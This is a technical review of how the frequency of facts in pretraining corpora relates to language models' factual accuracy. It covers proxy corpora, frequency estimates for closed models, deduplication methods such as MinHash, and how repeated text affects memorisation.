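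Another of their experiments makes a fairer comparison because it uses the same models and the same questions. When they gave the GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, the models also did better on rare facts than on common ones. Their disadvantage on rare facts without the passage must therefore come from what they stored in training.

Kandpal and colleagues ran the most direct test by changing the training data. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of relevant document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The deletions removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that had had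 few, because the first model rarely answered those correctly either.

This is good evidence that the answers to well-supported questions came from the deleted documents. It is weaker evidence of how accuracy depends on the number of documents, because the experiment removed every document for each question. Removing half or nine-tenths of them would have tested that. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare facts, because accuracy on them was already close to zero.

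The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. The researchers say they allowed for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but that doesn't separate the effect of the deletions from the effect of shorter training. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% removed, would have separated them. The drop on well-supported questions is probably too large for shorter training to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

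### Learning the pair without the fact

A model that gives the right answer may have learned the fact, or only that two names often appear together. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to distinguish these cases in BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. They counted how often a fact's subject and object appear in the same sentence in Wikipedia and a corpus of books, the text these models were trained on.

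For each subject, they compared the object that shares the most sentences with it to the runner-up. They measured how much more often the model chose the first, after adjusting for the size of the count. Many of the test sentences expressed a different relation or denied the right one. For example, BERT should not fill the blank in "Paris is not the capital of ___" with France, but a model that relies on co-occurrence will.

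Being the most frequent partner made an object 18.5 percentage points more likely to be the smaller BERT model's answer and 19.8 points more likely to be the larger one's. The effect was 14 to 17 points in four versions of ALBERT, a related model, but only 5.8 in a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained themselves. It was close to zero in models with random weights, as expected.

The effect varied widely between relations. In 25 retrained copies of BERT, the mean effect was about 58 points for capitals and for manufacturers, but only 1.9 points for places of birth, the relation in the Dante question. A small effect could mean that the model learned the relation properly or doesn't know the facts at all.

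Elazar and colleagues call these effects causal, although they did not alter any training data. The claim depends on the assumption that they observed every factor that influences both the counts and the answers. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and untestable, and they did not analyze how much a hidden factor could change the result, leaving that for future work. The models they tested are also small and old by current standards. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment needs weaker assumptions, but it can't separate the two kinds of learning, because deleting every document with both names removes both the stated fact and the co-occurrence.

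If models do learn from co-occurrence, the 40% of documents that the audit found useless could still help them answer correctly. For example, a page that mentions Dante and Florence could help even if it doesn't say where he was born. The relevant document count may then predict accuracy better than a perfect count of stated facts would, even though it is a worse measure of how often the fact appeared in the model's training data.

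Even when a text states a fact directly, a model may learn mostly that the subject and answer occur together. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), researchers trained models on ten wordings of each fact. The models associated each subject with its answer so strongly that negating the sentence hardly changed their preference for that answer.

### Twelve languages

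*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to languages other than English. (This is not the group that built infini-gram.) The researchers asked OLMo-7B about 1,197 facts in 12 languages and used WIMBD to count the documents in Dolma 1.7 that contain both names in each fact. Dolma 1.7 is the model's own training corpus, so they didn't need a proxy, but they searched the stored text rather than the training batches.

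Across all the languages, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of a correct answer was weak after 10,000 training steps, 0.95 after 30,000, and 0.93 after 400,000, when the model had processed about 1.7 trillion tokens. The researchers used counts from the whole corpus even for the early versions of the model, which is fair as long as the training order spread the facts evenly.

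They also tested whether a count can predict individual answers. For each language they chose the threshold that worked best, and predicted that the model would know every fact at or above it and no fact below it. They describe frequency as a strong predictor for many languages because the rule's accuracy was between 60% and 84%, well above random guessing. But a rule that makes the same prediction for every fact is a more demanding baseline than random guessing. The table shows that comparison for six of the languages, based on the error counts that Liu and colleagues published for facts whose names differ between languages.

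| Language | Threshold (documents) | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of one fixed prediction | Correct answers below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82.2% | 81.7% | 7 of 747 |
| Spanish | 5 | 58.5% | 53.3% | 106 of 497 |
| French | 19 | 62.4% | 60.4% | 134 of 570 |
| Russian | 201 | 70.2% | 69.0% | 319 of 336 |
| Chinese | 502 | 74.6% | 73.7% | 296 of 313 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 209 of 210 |

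The count adds about five points in Spanish and two or fewer in the other languages. In Arabic, the best rule in effect predicts that the model will get every fact wrong. The threshold is therefore of little use for individual facts, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.93 because that correlation describes groups of facts.

The last column shows the exceptions, correct answers about apparently rare facts. In Russian, Chinese and Arabic, they make up nearly all correct answers. Liu and colleagues attribute most of them to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. In support, they found that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. If they are right, a count in one language understates the relevant exposure. Kandpal and colleagues counted only in the English part of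 ROOTS, so their counts for BLOOM leave out any exposure to the same facts in its other languages.

Transfer may not explain all the exceptions. Many concern continents and religions, for which there are few possible answers, so a model could often guess correctly. Some counts may also be too low, which would inflate the number of exceptions. In Russian, the ending of "Florence" changes in the phrase "in Florence", so a search for the dictionary form of the name can miss documents that use the phrase.

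### Work from 2026

Newer studies cover more models, but they often measure frequency less directly. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked whether the references exist. They fitted this formula to 16 of the models:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex (a catalogue of research), and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. α, β and γ are fitted constants. Model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74% to 94% within single families of models. In a linear fit, ten times as many works on a topic added about 0.08 to the quality score. Ten times as many parameters added about 0.22 in the Llama family.

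But S isn't a count from any training text, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it mixes how often a model meets each fact with how many facts there are. A topic with a million papers has a million possible correct answers, while the narrowest topics in the study had fewer than 50. A frequency effect would produce the study's result, but so would models merely finding it easier to name ten real papers when there are more to choose from.

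Frequency also seems to affect whether a model uses the information in its prompt. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradict a fact they had memorised, such as a text that names London as Poland's capital. The models tended to give the memorised answer more often when the entities were frequent, though the effect varied in strength between models.

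## How well do other corpora stand in for a model's training data?

Most of the counts described so far came from the models' own training text. When a researcher has to use a proxy corpus instead, the results depend on how closely its counts match those in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues published the most direct evidence on this when they compared the relevant document counts for TriviaQA questions in five corpora. Their purpose was to find out whether developers could teach models more rare facts by adding more varied text.

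### Five corpora, one set of questions

The table gives the rank correlation between the counts in each pair of corpora.

| | ROOTS (English part) | Pile | C4 | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | 0.97 | | | |
| C4 | 0.97 | 0.95 | | |
| OpenWebText | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | |
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

These figures are high for corpora that different groups built in different ways. OpenWebText, for example, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and is only 39 gigabytes, compared with the Pile's 825, yet ranking the questions by their counts in either corpus gives nearly the same order. A researcher who sorted TriviaQA questions into tenfold bands by their OpenWebText counts would probably get much the same accuracy curve for GPT-J as one who used counts from the Pile, the model's actual training data.

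There is a good case for using proxy corpora to study well-known facts in English. People write about the same capitals, films and footballers across the web, so any large sample will contain more about the famous ones. The corpora also share some of their text, but this doesn't make them worse proxies, because a closed model's developers probably used many of the same pages.

When the kind of text changes, as in the Wikipedia row, the correlations fall to between 0.87 and 0.91. An encyclopedia gives an obscure composer his own article, while the rest of the web hardly mentions him. If a closed model's training data includes a lot of licensed books, transcripts or machine-written text, the Wikipedia row may be a better guide to the likely agreement than the other rows.

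### Where the agreement may not hold

The correlations cover one set of questions, TriviaQA, and most of these are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the training data. When counts are spread this widely, a proxy can easily rank the questions in the right order. In the invented example below, the proxy overstates or understates every count by a factor of three, and the same errors are applied to two sets of five questions.

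| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the proxy | × 3 | ÷ 3 | × 3 | ÷ 3 | × 3 |
| Wide spread, real count | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wide spread, proxy count | 30 | 33 | 3,000 | 3,333 | 300,000 |
| Narrow spread, real count | 10 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Narrow spread, proxy count | 30 | 5 | 60 | 8 | 90 |

The proxy orders the questions in the widely spread set perfectly, giving a rank correlation of 1, but the correlation is only 0.5 in the narrow set. A correlation of 0.96 over all of TriviaQA can therefore coexist with much weaker agreement among questions that have fewer than 100 documents, which are the questions that claims about the long tail depend on.

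Dropping questions with no relevant documents makes this worse. The Pile is about 21 times the size of OpenWebText, so if the two had the same composition, a fact with ten documents in the Pile would have an expected count of about 0.5 in OpenWebText, and the actual count would often be zero. If Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions separately for each corpus, their comparison leaves out the very cases in which a proxy fails completely.

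All five sets of counts also come from the same entity linker, so its mistakes recur in every corpus. If the linker misses a stage name, the same fact looks rare in all five, which raises the correlation. These shared errors don't matter if the correlation is used to judge whether the same search of the real training data would have ranked the questions in the same order. But they make the correlation overstate how well a proxy count tracks the model's exposure to a fact. The comparison is also between stored texts, so it ignores how many times a model trained on each source.

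*Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) compares OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a web corpus called ukWac, and reports significant differences in their vocabulary and composition. It warns against estimating a word's probability by dividing its occurrences by the size of the corpus, because a word's occurrences often cluster within documents. Suppose a rare surname occurs 500 times in a corpus, 450 of them in one family history. A corpus of the same size without that document would contain the name 50 times. To reduce this effect, the paper caps unusually high counts within single documents before adding them up.

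Kandpal and colleagues counted each document once, however often it repeated a name, so bursts can't affect their figures in this way. Bursts can still affect studies that count occurrences. The problem is again worst for rare terms, because a common word's total comes from so many pages that one burst hardly changes it.

The five-corpus comparison can't show how closely corpora agree on numbers, computer code, technical vocabulary or languages other than English. There is some reason to expect less agreement on these, because developers vary in how much code and how much of each language they include, whereas nearly all include a large amount of ordinary English web text.

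### The same web through different filters

Even corpora that start from the same raw material can differ in a consistent direction. C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu all derive from Common Crawl, but their developers filtered it differently, and FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely the words in each corpus match those in common benchmarks. Their measure is the unigram cross-entropy:

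UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, P(w) is the share of the corpus's words that are w, and the sum runs over every distinct word in the benchmark. The result is in bits, and a lower value means that the benchmark's words are more common in the corpus. For example, if a benchmark consists of two words in equal numbers, and one appears once per 1,000 words in the corpus and the other once per 4,000, the value is about 11 bits. If both words were twice as common in the corpus, it would be about 10. A value one bit lower therefore means that the benchmark's words are, on average, twice as frequent.

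Kim and colleagues then trained models from scratch on each corpus with the same recipe, so differences in training couldn't explain differences in scores. The table shows cross-entropy and accuracy for their largest models, which have 3.36 billion parameters and were trained on 60 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 11.19 bits, 73.7% | 11.55 bits, 70.2% | 11.65 bits, 60.8% |
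| SciQ (science) | 11.47 bits, 90.8% | 11.86 bits, 89.7% | 12.03 bits, 83.9% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 11.21 bits, 46.6% | 11.06 bits, 48.5% | 11.04 bits, 49.0% |
| PIQA (household tasks) | 11.62 bits, 75.1% | 11.49 bits, 75.9% | 11.39 bits, 76.3% |
| SWAG (everyday events) | 11.41 bits, 49.4% | 11.10 bits, 52.8% | 11.24 bits, 50.9% |

Kim and colleagues compare each corpus with a benchmark, but their figures can also be used to compare the corpora with each other. On average, the words in SciQ are 1.48 times as frequent in FineWeb-Edu as in C4, while the words in HellaSwag are 1.13 times as frequent in C4 as in FineWeb-Edu. Replacing one corpus with the other therefore changes the frequency of science vocabulary relative to everyday vocabulary by a factor of about 1.7. These averages include words like "the" and "of", whose frequency presumably varies little between corpora, so the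 change for science terms must be larger.

A factor of 1.7 is small next to counts that range over several orders of magnitude, so it is compatible with Kandpal and colleagues' high correlations. But the error is systematic. If a model were trained on FineWeb-Edu and a researcher counted terms in C4, nearly all the scientific terms would look rarer than they were in training. This would matter little in a study that compared common and rare chemical elements, but a good deal in one that compared chemistry with celebrity gossip, because the model would seem to do surprisingly well on science for how rare the terms appeared to be.

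The gap also appears with OpenWebText, which Kim and colleagues measured for smaller models. The words in PIQA are about 1.3 times as frequent in C4 as in OpenWebText, which is plausible if Reddit users link to news more often than to household instructions.

The study also shows that a sample can cover nearly all of a benchmark's running text and still miss some of its rare words. Kim and colleagues found that the words in a 5% sample of DCLM, about 30 billion tokens, make up more than 99.9% of the running text of seven benchmarks. Yet 4.5% of the distinct words in those benchmarks were absent from the sample. The missing words are so rare that together they hardly affect an average over running text, but they are the words that a study of rare terms needs to measure.

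In every row of the table, the corpus with the lower cross-entropy produced the better model. This is only an association, since the corpora also differ in quality and subject matter. Kim and colleagues also varied the match within a single corpus. They ranked the documents in DCLM by how well their words matched the seven benchmarks, kept between 20% and 100% of them, and trained models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend. When they did the same with FineWeb-Edu, the rise was about 8 points per bit.

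The differences between filtered versions of the web are large enough to change what a model can do, at least on benchmarks of this kind. Word counts may not be the cause, because selecting documents with the vocabulary of science exams also selects documents that explain science. The measure also doesn't rank the corpora correctly for tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English, so researchers can't use it to judge whether a proxy is adequate for studies like that of Razeghi and colleagues.

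### What researchers have used for closed models

Kandpal and colleagues needed counts for GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI has not released. They counted documents in OpenWebText and scaled the counts up to the size of GPT-3's training data. If the real data were 20 times as large, for example, a fact with 40 documents in OpenWebText would get an estimate of 800. This assumes that the additional text has the same composition as OpenWebText. The only support for that assumption is OpenAI's description of how it collected its data, which resembles the way OpenWebText was made. Kandpal and colleagues put the results in an appendix because the counts may be inaccurate and because they were unsure of the models' sizes and whether OpenAI had fine-tuned them.

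Multiplying every count by the same number shifts the accuracy curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope or the order of the questions. The scaling factor therefore doesn't affect the finding that GPT-3 does better on facts with more documents, but it would change any estimate of how many documents GPT-3 needs to learn a fact. Scaling also can't recover the counts of rare facts. With a factor of 20, no fact can have an estimated count between 1 and 19, and a fact missing from OpenWebText stays at zero however large the real corpus is.

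Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, used Wikipedia page views instead of a corpus. This assumes that people write about subjects in rough proportion to how often they look them up. The Wikipedia row in the five-corpus comparison doesn't support this method, because its figures describe the text of the articles, not their page views. Page views also measure the popularity of a single entity, so they probably fail for rare pairs just as single-entity document counts do.

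Readers can easily forget that a study used a proxy once its result is published. In their summary of related work, Kandpal and colleagues mention that Mallen and colleagues used popularity as a proxy, but the next sentence describes the finding as a correlation between accuracy and frequency in the pretraining data. PopQA provides good evidence that models answer questions about popular subjects more accurately. Extending that finding to exposure counts requires a separate comparison of page views with mentions in a training corpus.

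*Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) uses a more distant proxy to estimate how often the names of professions appeared in the training data of BERT and RoBERTa. The paper proposes using BookCorpus, a collection of books in both models' training data, but takes its counts from Google's Ngram service, which searches a different and much larger collection of scanned books. For each year from 1700 to 2000, it multiplies a profession's relative frequency by the number of words from that year, then adds up the results. Including three centuries of print will make "blacksmith" look more common, and "programmer" rarer, than they are in modern text. The paper calls the estimate "good enough", which may be true for separating very common professions from very rare ones.

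The same point explains why some studies can tolerate a rough proxy. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do better on common versions of a task than on equally difficult rare ones. One of its tasks is a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, because people have long used it online to hide spoilers and punchlines. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but decoded the same sentence as a warning about the apocalypse when the shift was 12.

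McCoy and colleagues assumed that the two models had trained on text much like the public web. They could not compare their counts with OpenAI's data, but this hardly matters for the cipher, because a proxy would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 to reverse the order of the two shifts. For letter counting, they used number frequencies from the first billion words of C4. In one example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29. A billion words is enough for this purpose, since a number that occurs once in a million words would appear about 1,000 times. The preference for round numbers is also unlikely to be peculiar to C4. A study that fitted a curve through hundreds of closely spaced counts would need a much better proxy.

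### When the result is no effect

A bad proxy can hide or distort a frequency effect. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3, to count the letters in 10,000 words. Because the training data of most of these models is private, they took word frequencies from a public list based on a trillion words of text. They assumed that this list reflects the training data of all eight models, and the only reason they give is that the models were trained on massive amounts of data from the internet.

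The rank correlation between a word's frequency and a model's errors was between −0.05 and 0.02. Measures of difficulty correlated with errors much more strongly. For the number of repeated letters in a word, for example, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.72. Fu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the difficulty of the counting rather than the frequency of the word.

The conclusion about whole words looks safe, although random errors in a proxy pull correlations towards zero. For errors in the list to reduce a real correlation of −0.4 to −0.04, its frequencies would have to correlate with the real ones at only about 0.1, and even Wikipedia and the Pile agree far better than that on TriviaQA. Most words in a random draw from a list of a third of a million will be uncommon, and agreement is likely to be weaker for those, though not as weak as 0.1.

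The conclusion about tokens is less secure. Fu and colleagues split each word with the model's own tokenizer, worked out how common the resulting tokens are from the same list, and describe the correlations with errors as close to zero. The correlations range from −0.08 to −0.15, and all eight models make fewer errors on words made of common tokens. The effect is small and may only reflect how the tokenizers split long words, but with 10,000 words, correlations of this size are very unlikely to be chance.

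What researchers count may matter more here than which corpus they use. Training data can contain "strawberry" a million times in recipes without containing any text that spells it out letter by letter. Such spellings are the relevant exposure for this task, and even a perfect count of the word in the real training data would not measure them.

### A test that swapped the proxy

Researchers can also test a proxy by replacing it with a very different one and checking whether the result changes. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for a method of guessing whether a passage was in a model's training data. The method compares the probability the model assigns to each token with that token's frequency in a reference corpus, and takes a confident prediction of a rare token as a sign that the passage was in the training data.

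Zhang and colleagues usually used part of C4 as their reference corpus for English. For one test on a Pythia model, they replaced it with a collection of court decisions. They measured how often the method scores a passage from the training data higher than one from outside it, so guessing would get 0.5. The results were 0.688 and 0.698 with one and ten gigabytes of C4, and 0.687 and 0.688 with the same amounts of court decisions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't sensitive to the choice of corpus.

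That doesn't mean that court decisions are a good proxy for the Pile, because the method barely uses the frequencies. It multiplies a token's probability under the model by the negative logarithm of the token's frequency, then caps the result, at 0.01 in this test. For example, a token might have a probability of 2% under the model and make up one in 100,000 tokens in C4 but one in 10,000 in the legal text. With natural logarithms, the products are 0.23 and 0.18. Both are far above the cap, so the token scores 0.01 with either corpus. Only tokens with a very low probability under the model can score below the cap.

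Getting the same result with a different proxy corpus is reassuring only if the frequencies affect the result. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious when discussing limitations, saying it remains uncertain how similar the reference frequencies are to the real ones. They could have tested that similarity directly for Pythia, because its training corpus is known.

### Estimating the counts from the model

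An alternative to using a proxy corpus is to predict counts from a model's internal states, as Merullo and colleagues did. For each of 24 relations, they replaced the model's many layers with a simple linear formula fitted to eight examples. They then measured how often the formula gave the same answer as the model, and how often an edit based on the formula changed the model's answer as intended. If the formula produces "The Beatles" from "John Lennon", the names probably appeared often in the training data.

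They fitted their regression to these measurements on one model and tested it on the other. An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the real count. The table compares the method with two alternatives, a regression that uses only the model's accuracy and the probability it assigned to the right answer, and a baseline that always predicts the average frequency.

| What was estimated | Internal encoding | Probability and accuracy | Average frequency |
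|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Single objects, OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Pairs, GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Pairs, OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

For single objects in GPT-J, such as the names of bands, the method was right about twice as often as the baseline. The results for OLMo were much weaker. For pairs, which matter most in studies of factual questions, the gain was 19 percentage points in GPT-J but only one point in OLMo. The baseline does well on pairs because most of their counts are close to the average, and Merullo and colleagues consider the improvement marginal. The GPT-J counts treated as real are also only document counts from the stored Pile.

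Some estimates are off by much more than a factor of ten, which is already a generous margin. The regression estimated the frequency of "Portuguese" at 845,406, compared with 561,005 in the Pile. But its estimate for the constellation Boötes was 974,550, which is 346 times the actual count. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in the Pile, but the regression estimated 5,826 from a question about Prince William's mother and 131 from the same question about Prince Harry. A search of any large English corpus would probably give a closer count for a name like hers.

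The method's errors come from a different source than a proxy corpus's errors, so it might still serve as a rough check on a proxy corpus. It is less suitable for testing whether frequency predicts accuracy, because the internal measurements it uses are closely related to accuracy, and the test would partly predict accuracy from itself. In the fully trained OLMo model, the share of successful edits for a relation was on average within 11 percentage points of the model's accuracy on that relation.

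## What does removing duplicates do to the counts?

Corpora also differ in how thoroughly their developers removed duplicates. Elazar and colleagues found that two-thirds of the documents in the Pile have at least one exact copy in the corpus, while C4 and OpenWebText have no exact copies. A name from a widely copied news story can therefore look frequent in one corpus and rare in another, even when both draw on the same web pages.

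### How developers find copies

The simplest method finds identical documents. Software computes a hash of each document, a short number derived from its text, and keeps one document for each hash. Two texts that differ by a comma get different hashes, so both stay.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that catch more duplicates. The first finds shared passages by joining the whole corpus into one sequence, building the kind of sorted list that infini-gram uses, and looking for neighbouring entries that begin with the same 50 tokens. It then deletes the passage from one of the two documents and leaves the rest of that document in place. A document might lose the paragraph that gives a composer's birthplace but still name the composer elsewhere. It would then still add to the count for the composer, but no longer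 to the count for the composer and the town together.

The second method, MinHash, looks for whole documents that are nearly the same. It works in five steps:

1. Cut each document into overlapping fragments, such as every run of five words.
2. Define the similarity of two documents as the number of fragments they share divided by the number of distinct fragments in either. This is the Jaccard index.
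3. Estimate the similarity without comparing the fragments directly. A hash function turns every fragment into a number, and the software keeps the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of numbers, its signature.
4. Divide the signatures into groups of numbers, and treat two documents as a possible match if they agree on every number in at least one group.
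5. Link the matching documents into clusters and keep one document from each.

The size and number of the groups set the similarity threshold. With r groups of b numbers each, the probability that two documents of similarity s become a possible match is

1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues used 450 groups of 20 hashes to find possible duplicates. Two texts with a similarity of 0.6 have about a 2% chance of being flagged as a possible match. The chance rises to 30% at 0.7 and to more than 99% at 0.8, so the threshold is fairly sharp. The researchers then checked each flagged pair by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other.

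Developers don't all define duplicates the same way. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes the web corpus DCLM, notes that MinHash defines them differently from BFF, the tool DCLM's developers adapted. BFF can remove single paragraphs as well as documents. *The Nordic Pile* (2023), on a corpus of Nordic languages, describes keeping one document from each group of linked matches. Two documents can be in the same group because both resemble a third, even if they aren't very similar to each other.

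Near-duplicates can also state different facts. A page of 300 words contains 296 runs of five words, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. Two such pages that differ in four well-separated words, which could be a name, a place and two dates, therefore share 276 of their 316 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.87.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues observed that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 and Wikipedia came from computer templates and differed only in details such as names and dates. In one pair from C4, one text advertises flights from Halifax to Basel and the other advertises flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. In Wikipedia, most of the duplicates they saw were automatically generated pages, such as the results of sports matches. If each page reports a different match, keeping one page per cluster can reduce the count of a rare fact from one to zero.

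### How much of a corpus is duplicated

The table shows exact duplicates in six of the corpora that Elazar and colleagues examined. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of documents that developers would remove by keeping only one copy of each text.

| Corpus | Documents with an exact copy | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pile | 66% | 35% |
| RedPajama | 49% | 26% |
| OSCAR | 38% | 34% |
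| S2ORC (research papers) | 33% | 17% |
| C4 | 0% | 0% |
| OpenWebText | 0% | 0% |

Removing duplicates would cut about the same share of documents from the Pile and OSCAR but would affect their counts of facts very differently. In OSCAR, a duplicated text has about eight copies on average, and the most common one, with 1.8 million copies, is a notice about registering on a forum, which is text few researchers ask models about. In the Pile, a duplicated text has about two copies on average, mostly because the Pile deliberately repeats some sources, so removing duplicates would largely undo that weighting. A fact that appears mainly in Wikipedia, which the Pile includes three times, could lose two-thirds of its count, while a fact from ordinary web pages might lose very little.

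A corpus without exact duplicates can still contain a lot of repeated text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that 3.04% of the documents in C4 were near-duplicates and that 7.18% of its tokens were in repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. One 61-word sentence of advice on wedding design occurred 61,036 times. In RealNews, a collection of news pages, the figures were 13.63% and 19.4%, partly because different sites publish the same article. Counts of people and events in the news are therefore especially sensitive to how developers remove duplicates.

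The measured rate of duplication also depends on the method. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a search for near-duplicates in the part of ROOTS that came from OSCAR. Comparing whole documents flagged about 0.7% of documents on average, but wrongly matched some long ones. For documents of more than 6,000 characters, the developers instead searched for long shared passages and found that duplicates made up 21.67% of the data on average.

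Web corpora built from Common Crawl can contain many copies of the same page, because Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web every month or so and revisits many of the same pages. Suppose a museum's page about one composer appears in 50 snapshots, and a festival's page about another composer appears in only one. If developers remove duplicates only within each snapshot, the corpus has 50 copies of the museum's page and one of the festival's. If they remove duplicates across all snapshots, it has one of each. If a researcher takes counts from the second version to study a model trained on the first, the two composers will look equally frequent.

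*LLM360 K2* (2025), a paper on an open model with 65 billion parameters, reports that the developers of the FineWeb corpus compared the two approaches and found that removing duplicates across snapshots can make training less efficient. They hypothesized that it removes a higher proportion of good documents. For their own corpus, TxT360, the K2 developers recorded how many duplicates of each document they had found. A researcher could use this record to produce two counts from the same corpus, one that counts each distinct document once and one that counts every copy.

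### One corpus, two sets of models

Researchers can use the two sets of Pythia models to study deduplication with everything else nearly constant. The standard models trained on the Pile, and the others trained on a deduplicated copy that Biderman and colleagues made using MinHash with a threshold of 0.87. All the models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the standard ones processed about 90% of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, and the others went through the deduplicated copy's 207 billion about 1.45 times.

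Suppose facts A and B each occur 100 times in the Pile. A appears in 100 distinct texts, while B appears in 10 distinct texts that each appear 10 times. If the mentions are spread evenly through training, the counts are as follows.

| Count | Fact A | Fact B |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus count, Pile | 100 | 100 |
| Corpus count, deduplicated Pile | 100 | 10 |
| Expected exposure count, standard model | 90 | 90 |
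| Expected exposure count, deduplicated model | 145 | 14.5 |

A researcher who searched the deduplicated copy to study a standard model would conclude that A is ten times as frequent as B, although the model processed them equally often. A researcher who searched the original Pile to study a deduplicated model would conclude that A and B are equally frequent, although that model processed A ten times as often. Searching the copy the model was trained on avoids both mistakes, and corpus counts then differ from exposure counts only by a constant factor.

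Few real facts are copied as unevenly as B. For well-known facts, duplicates probably change the order of the counts very little, since Kandpal and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.95 between relevant document counts in the Pile and in C4, which has no exact copies. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they may have used a version of the Pile without the deliberate repeats. Their copy was 825 gigabytes, while the one Elazar and colleagues examined was 1,369 gigabytes. Duplicates are more likely to change the order for rare facts, because a fact's ten mentions may all come from one press release.

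### Do copies teach as much as new texts?

Using the right version of the corpus gives a better exposure count, but a different count may better predict what a model learns. An exposure count gives the tenth copy of a press release the same weight as a tenth independent article. If models learn less from copies, the standard Pythia models should be more accurate about A than about B, even though they processed both 90 times.

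Models memorise wording more when their training text contains copies of it. In tests by Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* cites a 2022 paper by Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel as finding that deduplication reduces memorisation.

Inexact copies of a text also affect a model's predictions. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted invented sequences of 100 tokens into public-domain books and trained an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books. They then used the model's predictions to tell inserted sequences from new ones, and scored the results on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. A sequence inserted once scored 0.59, and one inserted ten times scored 0.90. Changing four tokens in every copy but the first lowered the score only to 0.87, and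 changing 32 lowered it to 0.68. A press release about the published version, Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), gives a somewhat lower estimate, that copies with 10% of their text changed keep 60% to 80% of the effect.

Removing exact duplicates leaves near-copies in place, so the resulting counts are still not counts of independent texts. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in the Pile had at least one other version that differed by four tokens or fewer.

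But a model that can recite a press release can't necessarily answer questions about it, and the evidence on answering questions is mixed. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier papers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that adding paraphrases raised the share of biographical facts a model memorised from 9.7% to 96.6%. Chang and colleagues (2024) inserted invented facts into pretraining and found that the model learned a little from each exposure and then gradually forgot it. In their tests, though, paraphrases worked worse than exact copies.

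Lee, Huang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li trained on batches of 96 sequences, and Chang and colleagues on batches of 2,048. When Lee, Huang and colleagues tested small batches, a 7-billion-parameter model improved for about 20 exposures to the same document, then got worse as it overfitted to that document. With nine paraphrases in rotation, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. With larger batches, more unrelated text accompanied each document and protected the model from overfitting, so paraphrases lost most of their advantage. This explanation is plausible, but the two earlier studies also differed in other ways, including sequence length.

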